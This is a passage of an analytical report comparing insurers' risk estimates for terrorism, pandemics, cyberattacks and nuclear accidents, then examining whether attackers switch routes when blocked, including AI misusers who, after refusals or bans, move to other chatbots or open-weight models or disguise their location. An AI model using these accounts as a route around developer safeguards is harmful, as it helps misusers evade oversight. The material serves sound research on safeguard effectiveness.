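RMS reports that when it allowed for near misses, technical failures and the size of each plot, the resulting frequency "aligns closely" with the one in its model, but it publishes neither frequency. It also sets the model's frequency from the same kind of evidence, so we would expect the two to agree closely even if the estimate were poor. A more convincing check would be to fit the model to one decade's plots and use it to predict the next decade's.

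The number of foiled plots is uncertain. Court records omit plots that never became public and include some that might never have become dangerous. Two of the five bomb plots on Woo's list were FBI sting operations, and RMS concedes that many of the roughly 30 plots since 2002 involved amateurs "with more enthusiasm than skill". Along with declassified totals, Ulrich asked for the stage each plot had reached and how confident the intelligence services were that it was real.

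Whether the total number of plots affects the predicted number of attacks depends on how the analyst estimates the share of plots that become attacks. If the share comes from the same list of plots, the total cancels out, so three attacks from 30 plots and three from 60 both give a prediction of three attacks in a decade. If the share comes from a formula such as Woo's, doubling the number of plots doubles the predicted number of attacks. Foiled plots are therefore better evidence about what terrorists attempt than about how often they succeed.

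### Checks by outsiders

Independent tests of the predicted frequencies are hard to find. Public bodies and academics have mostly used the vendors' models or avoided attack probabilities. The CBO used the RMS model to study how the federal backstop shares losses, but wrote that there was "no reliable way to predict" insured terrorism damage in a given year, PropertyCasualty360 reported.

Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security develop models based on individual attack events. Until reliable ones existed, they advised using population weighted by density as a simple indicator of risk. That measure also directs attention to big cities, so a detailed model has to outperform it to justify the extra effort. RAND, which published the study, has some connection to the industry because RMS co-founded its centre for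 terrorism risk policy.

Other studies assume an attack and calculate who would pay. Naamane (2025), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, describes a Government Accountability Office example in which the government would have borne $23 billion of a $50 billion loss under the 2014 rules, after recovering part of its payments. *Terrorism Insurance Under TRIA, 2002–2020* (2018) used RMS's software to estimate how losses from attacks in different cities would be divided among insurers, the government and others. The Treasury's annual exercise for insurers also starts from an assumed attack. These exercises can reveal a dangerous concentration of policies, but they don't test how likely the attack is.

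The magazine CFO reported that Robert Hartwig, then head of an insurance industry information body, told Congress that estimating attack frequency with any accuracy was "extraordinarily challenging, if not impossible in many circumstances". His members had an interest in saying so, because they could argue more strongly for a government backstop if nobody could price the risk. RMS also wanted the backstop renewed, but it was selling a model and told Congress that the frequency was well understood. The public record is too short to settle the disagreement.

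## How have pandemic, cyber and nuclear estimates compared with real losses?

Pandemics, computer failures and reactor accidents offer more chances to check estimates against losses than terrorism does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal article about advanced AI, reviews how insurers fared with each. Its main measure is the loss ratio, the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it earns. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% suggests they charged too much.

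The article argues that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have recognized it, even with little data, and that their ruinous losses come from dangers they never considered. The second claim has good support, but the claim about pricing is harder to establish because insurers cap what they pay, which holds down the loss ratio even when the estimate behind the premium is wrong.

### COVID-19

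Life insurers modelled pandemics long before 2020. They used records of past epidemics and epidemiological models to estimate excess deaths, those above the number in a normal year. European solvency rules also required them to hold capital for a pandemic. The standard formula adds 1.5 deaths per 1,000 insured people over a year. An insurer with a million customers, each covered for $100,000, must therefore be able to pay $150 million for 1,500 extra deaths.

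COVID-19 didn't surprise life insurers, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that they came through it fairly well. This shows they had enough money, but not that they had predicted the deaths accurately. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, who tend to have less life insurance than working parents. A disease that killed the same number of people in their thirties would have cost life insurers far more.

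Property insurers did much worse. Many sold business interruption insurance, which replaces income that a firm loses when it can't operate, and they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns or the supply shortages that followed. Many also believed their policies excluded pandemics, but some courts disagreed. Britain's Supreme Court sided mostly with policyholders in January 2021, while most American courts ruled for insurers on the ground that a virus doesn't physically damage a building.

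In May 2020, the insurance market Lloyd's of London expected non-life insurers to face $107 billion in pandemic claims that year. Those insurers later reported less than half that amount. Both figures are tiny compared with the total economic damage, which Trout and colleagues put at roughly $20 trillion for the United States alone.

Cyber insurers had unexpected losses too. Criminals exploited people's fear, faked public health notices, and broke into systems that companies had hurriedly opened to staff working from home.

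Property and cyber insurers hadn't connected their policies to a disease model, so the disease models didn't cause any of this. Even a perfect forecast of infections would have been useless to an insurer that considered only fires, floods and burst pipes as threats to a restaurant. To predict a restaurant's claims from an outbreak, a modeller also has to estimate whether the government will close restaurants, for how long, and whether a court will decide that the policy covers the loss.

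*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* defends insurers by pointing out that markets and governments also failed to foresee the lockdowns. But a few people in the industry had seen that an epidemic could cost businesses income. Metabiota, an epidemic-modelling company, worked with the reinsurer Munich Re and the broker Marsh on a policy that would compensate businesses for such losses. It launched in 2018, but hardly anyone bought it.

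### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of catastrophe bonds to raise money for poor countries facing an epidemic. The modelling firm AIR analysed the risk for investors and later determined whether an outbreak had met the conditions for a payout.

The riskier class, worth $95 million, paid investors 11.1 percentage points a year above a benchmark interest rate. At that price, an investor who cared only about the average return would break even if the chance of losing the whole investment was about one in nine a year. Investors normally want to do better than break even, so they probably thought the chance was lower, but they evidently didn't consider a payout remote.

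For a coronavirus, the bonds paid out only if at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, enough people had died in more than one country, and the number of cases was still growing. COVID-19 met all these conditions in April 2020, a month after the World Health Organization called it a pandemic. The bonds and some related contracts then released about $196 million for 64 countries, and investors in the riskier class of bonds lost all the money they had put in.

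One payout in three years is compatible with almost any plausible probability, so it is little evidence that AIR's model failed. The trigger was the bigger problem, because it delayed the money until the disease had spread around the world. The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people but did not meet the trigger, because almost all of them died in one country.

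### NotPetya and the war exclusion

NotPetya was malicious software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and destroyed data at companies around the world. The White House later estimated the total damage at $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the insured loss at $3 billion, compared with $60 million for WannaCry, another large attack a few weeks earlier.

American cyber insurers nevertheless had a loss ratio of 32.4% that year, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. According to the article, this suggests that insurers had successfully priced in attacks of this kind.

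That inference is doubtful, because much of the loss fell on other kinds of insurance. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion, nearly half the insured total, on its property policies. The property insurers had provided silent coverage for a cyberattack, so their losses don't appear in the cyber insurers' ratio. That ratio was also below 40%, which by the article's own standard suggests that cyber insurers were charging too much, and insurers that charge too much can survive a loss they didn't predict.

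Merck's insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded hostile or warlike action, and several governments had blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The New Jersey courts ruled that the exclusion didn't apply to a cyberattack on a company far from any fighting. An appeal court upheld the decision in May 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

A modeller could have predicted exactly how NotPetya would spread and still have been wrong by $1.4 billion about what insurers owed, because the payment depended on whether the exclusion held. If lawyers had given the exclusion a 50% chance of holding, the expected payment would have been $700 million, but the insurers would owe either nothing or the full amount. A model that used the average would therefore have understated the worst case by half.

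### CrowdStrike and the outage of November 2025

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. A model that simulates only the choices of criminals would leave out this kind of accident, although an accident can stop as many businesses at once as an attack can.

Trout and colleagues put American losses from the outage at tens of billions of dollars. The modelling firm CyberCube published an estimate of insured losses six days after the outage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the range as $400 million to $1.5 billion. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, even though the cause and timing of the outage were already known.

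Most cyber losses are uninsured. Trout and colleagues report that among businesses with cyber insurance, the policy covers only 28% of the losses from an average breach, and that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the whole economy. Policies have limits and deductibles, and cover for interrupted business often begins only after a waiting period of several hours. An attack can matter greatly to a government but cost insurers little, as the largely uninsured SolarWinds attack of 2020 did.

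Uncertainty about the size of a loss multiplies with uncertainty about the share that was insured. An outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 caused an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion in losses, according to *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026). The article doesn't specify whether these are economic or insured losses. If they are economic losses and insurance covered between 1% and 10% of them, insurers would owe between $50 million and $1.5 billion, which is a thirtyfold range compared with the threefold range for economic losses.

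### Estimates of a cyber catastrophe

None of these events was close to the catastrophes that cyber modellers worry about most. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects published estimates of those catastrophes, and the table shows some of them.

| Year | What the estimate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | US economic losses over five years, chosen scenarios | $1,024 billion |
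| 2018 | Economic losses of the world's financial sector, 100-year return period | $270–350 billion |
| 2019 | US insured losses, chosen scenarios | $23.8 billion |
| 2023 | US economic losses over five years, chosen scenarios | $1,100 billion |
| 2023 | US insured losses, 250-year return period | $30 billion |

The article suggests that the estimates may differ by no more than a factor of ten once differences in definition are removed. This may be true, but the table can't confirm it because no two modellers measured the same thing. The two estimates of about a trillion dollars don't show that the models agree, because each total depends on the scenario someone chose. A fair comparison would run the rival models on one portfolio of policies, with the same return period and contract terms.

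Events since 2017 can't show whether the larger figures are right either. NotPetya's worldwide insured loss was a tenth of the 2023 estimate for the United States at a 250-year return period. If that estimate is exactly right, there is still a 96% chance that no loss that large would occur in ten years.

The clearest failure of cyber pricing came in 2020 and 2021, when loss ratios rose sharply and insurers quickly raised premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats this as a failure to foresee the pandemic, and notes in support that loss ratios and premiums later returned to their old levels. Trout and colleagues describe the same episode as a surge in ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They think insurers could have reduced it by insisting earlier on controls such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity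 at login.

Both explanations could be partly right. But the fall in loss ratios isn't evidence for the pandemic explanation, because insurers had begun to demand better security by then, which would also have reduced claims. If the pandemic caused the surge, insurers have to consider unfamiliar links between different kinds of disaster in their next estimate. If ransomware gangs had just found a more profitable method, insurers have to allow for an intelligent adversary who may find another in any year.

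There is better evidence that few cyber insurers were badly wrong. Even among those writing the largest and most complex policies, only about one in twenty had a loss ratio above 100% between 2015 and 2017. The worst ratios rarely passed 130%, and those insurers typically recovered within a year or two. This is a good record for ordinary claims but weaker evidence about catastrophes, because most cyber policies have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe.

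### Did nuclear insurers know better than the government?

Trout and colleagues cite nuclear power as proof that insurers can price a catastrophe with hardly any data. They say the pricing was "remarkably accurate" by the 1970s. According to them, insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), while a government report estimated one per 20,000.

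*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* traces the first figure to *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), which inferred the probability from the premiums that insurers charged. The second figure comes from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which engineers calculated the probability using event trees.

*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) shows how to infer the chance of a nuclear accident from insurance premiums. It uses a method that Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, presented in 1973 at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island power plant. Insurers sold liability cover in layers and charged less per million dollars for the higher layers, which only a larger accident would reach. Denenberg assumed that 42% of each premium went to expenses and 58%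 to expected claims. Dividing the expected claims on $1 million of cover by $1 million gives the implied chance of an accident that reaches that layer.

| Layer of cover | Yearly premium per $1 million | Left for claims | Implied chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $32,500 | $18,850 | 1 in 53 |
| $2–5 million | $16,250 | $9,425 | 1 in 106 |
| $6–10 million | $6,500 | $3,770 | 1 in 265 |
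| $11–20 million | $3,250 | $1,885 | 1 in 531 |
| $21–40 million | $1,625 | $943 | 1 in 1,061 |
| $41–95 million | $1,000 | $580 | 1 in 1,724 |

In March 1979 one of the reactors at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Damage claims came to $25 million, which falls in the fifth layer, so the insurers' premiums implied an accident of this size about once in 1,060 reactor-years. The government's Reactor Safety Study implied one in 33,000. American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years in total, so the insurers' implied frequency was too low by a factor of about two and the government's by a factor of about 66.

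Wood cautions that no insurer said the chance was 1 in 1,060, and that a premium also has to reward the insurer for taking a risk. If only 30% of the premium was for expected claims, the implied chance was 1 in 2,050, and the insurers were wrong by a factor of four. The price of the top layer is even harder to interpret because it was a minimum fee, so we can infer little from it about what anyone believed. It stayed at $1,000 from $41 million to $95 million, although larger accidents are surely rarer, and the manager of the insurance pools said that no company would tie up its money for less.

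A single accident also gives only a rough estimate of the rate. One accident in 500 reactor-years is statistically compatible with any rate from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, so it can't distinguish 1 in 400 from 1 in 1,060, or rule out 1 in 5,000. It does discredit the government's estimate of 1 in 33,000 for an accident of this size, because at that rate there was only a 1.5% chance of seeing one within 500 reactor-years.

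The figure of 1 in 400 has a further weakness. Chernick and colleagues published their study more than two years after the accident, and insurers could have taken the accident into account in any premium they set in between. Denenberg's premiums don't have this problem, because he presented them in 1973.

### Near misses and the longer record

Engineers got more evidence by counting near misses, as terrorism modellers did with foiled plots. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992) estimates the chance that each incident would have damaged the reactor core, and adds up those chances for each year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites this study to show that insurers had been more accurate than the government.

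NRC (1982) told its licensing boards that an earlier estimate of the same kind gave about 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year. The insurers' supposed 1 in 400 is well within that range. But Three Mile Island was one of the three events that contributed most to the estimate, so the estimate isn't independent of the test Wood had already made.

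The nuclear industry's safety institute, INPO, concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high. That would put the rate between about 1 in 6,700 and 1 in 17,600 and make the government's estimate look better than the insurers'. NRC (1983) explains part of the gap. INPO counted reactor-years up to 1982 but left out the near misses after 1979, which artificially lowers the rate. It also assumed that repairs made after past accidents would work, which is reasonable when forecasting the 1980s but doesn't help in judging a premium from 1973.

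*General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear accidents, uses a longer record and counts 11 core meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or about one in every 1,300. By that measure, the insurers' figure of 1 in 400 was about three times too high, and the figure of 1 in 20,000 was about fifteen times too low. The insurers may have been closer than this suggests. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, finds that accidents have become less frequent since the 1970s, so an average over the whole period would understate the rate when insurers set those premiums.

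However, all these comparisons are mismatched, because liability premiums and counts of meltdowns measure different events, even though Three Mile Island happened to be both a meltdown and a liability loss. Liability insurance pays for harm to other people, and a core can melt without causing much such harm. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that most meltdowns would not kill anyone immediately.

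The insurers' estimates appear to have been within a factor of about three, while the government engineers' estimates were much further off. That is a good result for insurers with so little data, but "remarkably accurate" is too strong. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group opposed to nuclear power, also did well without an insurer's financial incentive. In 1977 it made rough corrections to the Reactor Safety Study that raised the study's expected damage about sixtyfold, close to the factor of 66 that the accident suggested.

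Wood explains that the engineers' estimate was too low because an event tree includes only the sequences its creators thought of, and every omission lowers the total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually withdrew the study as an official document.

Insurers also seem able to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. They inspect each site and add a surcharge where they find problems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the insurers' ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with INPO's safety index. Charging riskier plants more is useful even if premiums are too high or too low overall, because it rewards operators who take more care.

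### The accidents that insurers did not price

Premiums give no information about accidents with losses above the coverage limit, which was $95 million in 1973. After adjusting for inflation, the private pool has hardly raised that limit since 1957, and American law leaves larger losses to other arrangements. Wood points out that insurers may have refused to sell more cover for several reasons. They might have thought a larger accident was likely, or thought it very unlikely but feared it would come before they had collected enough premiums to pay for it.

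Losses above the limit may make up most of the risk. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* fits a Pareto distribution, in which very large values are much more common than in a bell curve, to the cost of nuclear accidents. With the fitted parameters, the expected damage is infinite unless the modeller sets a maximum.

Suppose, for example, that accidents ten times as costly are only five times as rare. Accidents costing around $1 billion then contribute twice as much to the average loss as those costing around $100 million, accidents costing around $10 billion contribute twice as much again, and the average grows without limit. Real losses have some maximum, but the average depends almost entirely on where the modeller sets it. An insurer whose payout is capped at $95 million doesn't need to estimate that maximum, because losses above the cap don't increase what it pays.

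The same study estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years, and a 50% chance of one at least as costly as Chernobyl within 27. No accident as costly as Three Mile Island happened in the first ten years. Since the study gave that outcome a 50% chance, it is little evidence for or against the forecast.

### Four kinds of error

An estimate can be wrong about how often losses happen, how large they are, how many arrive together, or what the contract covers.

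| Case | What the estimate missed | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | Accidents were much more frequent | Frequency |
| Cyber claims in 2020 and 2021 | Criminals made more successful attacks | Frequency |
| Nuclear damage above the limit | Rare accidents dominate the average cost | Severity |
| Lockdowns | One decision closed thousands of insured businesses | Correlation |
| NotPetya | One program hit many companies, and property policies had to pay | Correlation and wording |
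| Business interruption claims | Some courts found cover that insurers thought they had excluded | Wording |
| Pandemic bonds and Ebola | The trigger required deaths in a second country | Wording |

Modellers put most of their effort into frequency and severity, but correlation and wording produced the worst surprises for insurers in this list. Correlation errors are easy to miss because they needn't affect the average. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 restaurants, each with a 1% chance of having to close in a given year. If the closures are independent, the insurer will see about 100 a year, and the number will exceed about 126 only once in 200 years. If the sole cause is a national lockdown, the insurer will see no closures in most years and 10,000 in a bad one. The average annual loss is the same, but the 200-year probable maximum loss is about 80 times larger. (A fault in a widely used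 AI model could produce claims in the same pattern.)

Errors in policy wording are the easiest to correct, because an insurer can change the wording at renewal without learning anything new about viruses or software. But the new wording applies only to later losses, and neither the insurer nor the policyholder knows how a court will interpret it until a claim is large enough to litigate.

### Pressure to prefer the lower estimate

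Insurers don't always want the most accurate model. The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, quotes an unnamed modeller who says that insurers generally buy the model "that produces a lower loss estimate" because it lets them do more business. This is one person's opinion about models of natural disasters, but the incentive is easy to understand, since a model that shows higher losses may also force an insurer to hold more capital.

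An insurer's choice of model can introduce a bias even if every model on the market is unbiased. Suppose three models are each right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 30%. An insurer that always buys the one with the lowest estimate will on average use a figure about 25% too low. More competing models make the bias worse, because the lowest of ten estimates is usually further below the true value than the lowest of three.

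According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers in new markets may deliberately charge too little at first to win customers and collect claims data sooner than their rivals. Where claims take decades to appear, as with asbestos, an underwriter may also be tempted to sell cheap policies now and leave the losses to a successor.

Nuclear insurers were under much less pressure of this kind, because they sold cover jointly through pools. A pool with a monopoly doesn't lose customers to a rival with a more optimistic model. It may also charge more than the risk justifies, and Wood acknowledges that the pools had ample opportunity for collusion. Denenberg's method assumes normal profits, so any excess profit would raise its estimate of the chance of an accident. The insurers' premiums seem to show foresight because the government's estimate turned out to be much too low, but some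 of that apparent foresight could have been excess profit.

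## When one route is blocked, do attackers take another?

The benefit of a safeguard depends on what people do after it stops them. In attack substitution, which criminologists call displacement, attackers switch to another target, method, time or tool after a defence makes their first choice harder. Game-theoretic models assume that attackers switch whenever another route serves them better, and insurers' terrorism models assume that they look for the easiest route. Economists and criminologists have tested these ideas on real attacks and crimes, with rather different results.

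### Metal detectors and embassy walls

In 1978, the economist William Landes found that hijackings had become much rarer after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to crime prevention research, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings.

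But we can't tell from a count of hijackings whether the would-be hijackers gave up or turned to something else. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) therefore looked at other types of attack as well, using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which has an equation for each type of attack that predicts the number of attacks from the numbers of every type in earlier quarters. They combined it with intervention analysis, which adds a term to each equation for each policy. The term switches on when the policy starts, and its size is the estimated change in that type of attack. The method can therefore detect a rise in kidnappings after a policy aimed at hijackings.

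They evaluated six policies, including these three.

| Policy | Attacks that fell | Attacks that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors in airports | Hijackings, diplomatic incidents | Kidnappings, barricade missions, assassinations |
| Fortified embassies (long run) | Barricade missions | Assassinations |
| US "get tough" laws of 1984 and raid on Libya in 1986 | No noticeable long-term effect on attacks against US interests | None reported |

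In the University of Alabama article, Enders compared terrorist groups to businesses, saying that the groups turn to similar types of attack if one type starts to require more resources. Hijackers who want hostages to bargain with can instead kidnap people, or seize a building and hold the people inside, which is called a barricade mission.

Some other types of attack declined along with hijackings. Enders and Sandler found strong evidence of complements (types of attack that rise and fall together) as well as substitutes, so a defence can prevent more attacks than its designers intended, or fewer.

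The study had no comparison group without metal detectors. The United States and Cuba also signed an agreement against hijacking in February 1973, a few weeks after screening began, and the effects of the two are hard to separate in quarterly data. That weakens the case that metal detectors caused the whole fall in hijackings. It weakens the case for substitution less, because hijackers who had lost Cuba as a refuge would also have had reason to switch to other kinds of attack.

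A defence can be worth having even if some attackers switch to other kinds of attack. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) judged metal detectors the most successful of the four policies they examined. The results of protecting embassies are more worrying. According to NSF, the US science agency that funded Enders and Sandler's research, Sandler concluded that a shift from attacking facilities to attacking people may have meant fewer incidents but more harm to people. For example, if six assassinations that kill two people each replace ten sieges that kill one each, incidents fall by 40% but deaths rise by 20%, so counting only incidents would make the policy look successful.

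Some expected shifts didn't happen. After September 2001, rich countries tightened their security, and analysts feared that terrorists would move to countries too poor to do the same. The same economists tested this with data up to 2003. They found a shift towards the Middle East and Asia, but no general shift towards poor countries, except in attacks with American casualties. Two years is a short period for such a test. Rigorous evaluations of counterterrorism measures are also very rare, so much of the evidence on substitution by terrorists comes from a few economists.

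### What burglars do instead

Criminologists have far more cases to study. Situational crime prevention uses measures such as better locks, fences or lighting to make a crime harder or riskier at a particular place. Its critics have long said that the crime just moves elsewhere.

Guerette and Bowers tested this claim in 2009 by reviewing more than 200 evaluations. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, 102 of these allowed some check on whether crime had moved, with 574 checks in total. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each check was consistent with displacement or with its opposite, a spread of benefits, in which crime also falls among targets outside the scheme. They found displacement in 26% of the checks and a spread of benefits in 27%.

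The 26% is the share of checks that found displacement, not the share of offenders who moved. A check counts towards it whether a few thefts moved to the next street or most of them did. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that displaced crime is usually smaller than the gain from the scheme. Suppose new lighting cuts thefts in a car park from 100 a year to 60, while thefts in nearby car parks rise by 10. This counts as displacement, but the lighting still prevents 30 thefts a year, three quarters of the 40 it seemed to prevent.

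Police operations aimed at small areas have produced similar results. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, concluded that the benefits were more likely to spread to nearby areas than crime was to move there. Crime also fell in most of the surrounding areas, though they couldn't test this statistically. A general fall in crime across a city would produce the same pattern.

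Studies like these can also miss displacement. If 40 burglaries move from one estate to the rest of a city that already has 2,000 a year, the city's total rises by 2%. Chance often changes a total of that size by about 45. A burglar who switches to card fraud won't appear in the burglary figures. The reviews are therefore good evidence that crime doesn't usually move to nearby areas, but weaker evidence about moves farther away.

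A plausible reason why so many offenders stop is that much crime depends on a convenient place, such as an industrial area that is empty at night (European Crime Prevention Network, *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?*, 2022). Many people who lose an easy target there are expected to give up instead of looking for another.

### Which people switch

Differences between the attackers help explain the two sets of findings. Many burglars take an opportunity when they see one, while a group with a political demand and months to plan has a strong reason to look for a second route. The second route also has to serve the same purpose without too much difficulty or risk. Hijackers could take hostages elsewhere with the weapons they already had, but a car thief who can't defeat an electronic lock might have to learn a different kind of crime.

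Switching can be easier for someone who misuses a chatbot than for either. Another company's chatbot can do much the same things, and opening an account takes minutes. A blocked user can also use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, get help from a person, or do without AI.

But misusers vary enormously in commitment, from government agencies to curious teenagers. The 26% from crime prevention probably wouldn't predict a government agency's behavior well, nor would the record of terrorist groups predict a teenager's. To predict the effect of a safeguard, a developer would need separate estimates for different kinds of user.

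### What blocked AI users did next

Developers' threat reports contain a few cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, covering five of the six themes in the original plan. The refusal delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most.

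The user had plenty of alternatives. The wider operation had at least hundreds of staff and ran Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers. The user had also drafted the main elements of the plan before asking for help, so they may not have needed much more help after the refusal.

Hardly anyone saw the campaign. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. By the user's own count, social media companies had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so the refusal shouldn't get credit for the small audience.

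Some banned users return to the same company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption and used it to write prompts for making videos, apparently with other models. OpenAI says it increasingly finds malicious users who work with several models, so a ban by one company may cut off only some of the models they use.

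Other users don't switch even when a substitute is free. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts criticizing American technology policy. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so they had to disguise their location, although they could have downloaded a Chinese model. OpenAI says it can't determine why they chose an American one. They may have found it better or just been used to it.

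None of this shows what share of blocked users switch. A developer sees the users who come back, but can't tell those who gave up from those who moved to a model on their own computer, because both stop using the service.

Investigators also lose sight of misusers who move to open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused its Claude models, including in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. A company can't easily do this with a model that runs on someone else's hardware. Because the user returned to ChatGPT for editing, OpenAI learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead.

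### How far behind are open-weight models?

Someone trying to misuse AI loses little by switching to an open-weight model if it is nearly as good as the model that refused. Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time since the best closed models performed at the same level.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and a model from almost seven months earlier on a long attack. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists lags in both hacking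 and general ability.

| Measured by | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed, but Epoch AI's later figure is near the top of AISI's range, and the two used different tests. A four-month lag is also a larger difference in ability than it sounds, because closed models improve quickly. Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

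*How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This is plausible because developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not. If the same factor applied to Epoch AI's general index, the four-month lag would be nearly eight months.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed significantly below the newest closed models. It completed 17 of 32 steps in a test, about 60% of the 28.5 that leading American models completed, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But if an attack needs all 32 steps, completing 17 doesn't help an attacker who can't do the rest.

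Judgments about particular AI skills soon go out of date. In July 2026 Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep said that no open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was close to Anthropic's Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model had started from security fixes that were already public but hadn't reached users, which is easier than starting from a suspected flaw. Even so, few people would have expected this from an open-weight model three months earlier.

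### A safeguard that prevents 58% of the harm

Suppose 100 people want to misuse an AI model, and 10 of them would succeed if it had no safeguards. A new safeguard blocks all 100. Sixty switch to a weaker model, with which 6% succeed. Thirty go on without AI, and 2% of them succeed. The other 10 give up. The expected number of successes is

60 × 0.06 + 30 × 0.02 + 10 × 0 = 4.2.

The safeguard therefore prevents 5.8 of the 10 successes, or 58% of the harm if every success does the same damage. A test of the safeguard alone would show that it stops 100% of attempts. The numbers are invented, although the ratio of 6% to 10% happens to be close to the ratio of Kimi K3's 17 steps to 28.5.

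If there were no weaker model and those 60 people also went on without AI, there would be 1.8 successes and the safeguard would prevent 82% of the harm. The weaker model therefore lowers the share of harm prevented from 82% to 58%, and the share falls further as that model improves.

| Success rate with the weaker model | Successes that remain | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no better than working without AI) | 1.8 | 82% |
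| 4% | 3.0 | 70% |
| 6% | 4.2 | 58% |
| 8% | 5.4 | 46% |
| 10% (as good as the blocked model) | 6.6 | 34% |

The last row is probably too optimistic. It assumes that 30 people still work without AI even though a substitute as good as the blocked model is available. If they switched to it too, there would be 9 successes and the safeguard would prevent only 10% of the harm.

The people who switch may also be the most capable. Suppose 20 of the 100 are skilled and succeed 40% of the time with the unguarded model, while the other 80 succeed 2.5% of the time, so there are still 10 successes. Sixty people switch as before, including all 20 skilled ones, and everyone's chances fall in the same proportions as in the first example. Successes fall to 5.55, so the safeguard prevents 44.5% of the harm instead of 58%.

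A low price can make up for some of a model's weakness by letting attackers try more often. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker who makes two independent attempts, each with a 6% chance of success, has an 11.6% chance of succeeding at least once, which is better than a single attempt with a 10% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that fails a task once will often fail it again, so repetition helps less than this.

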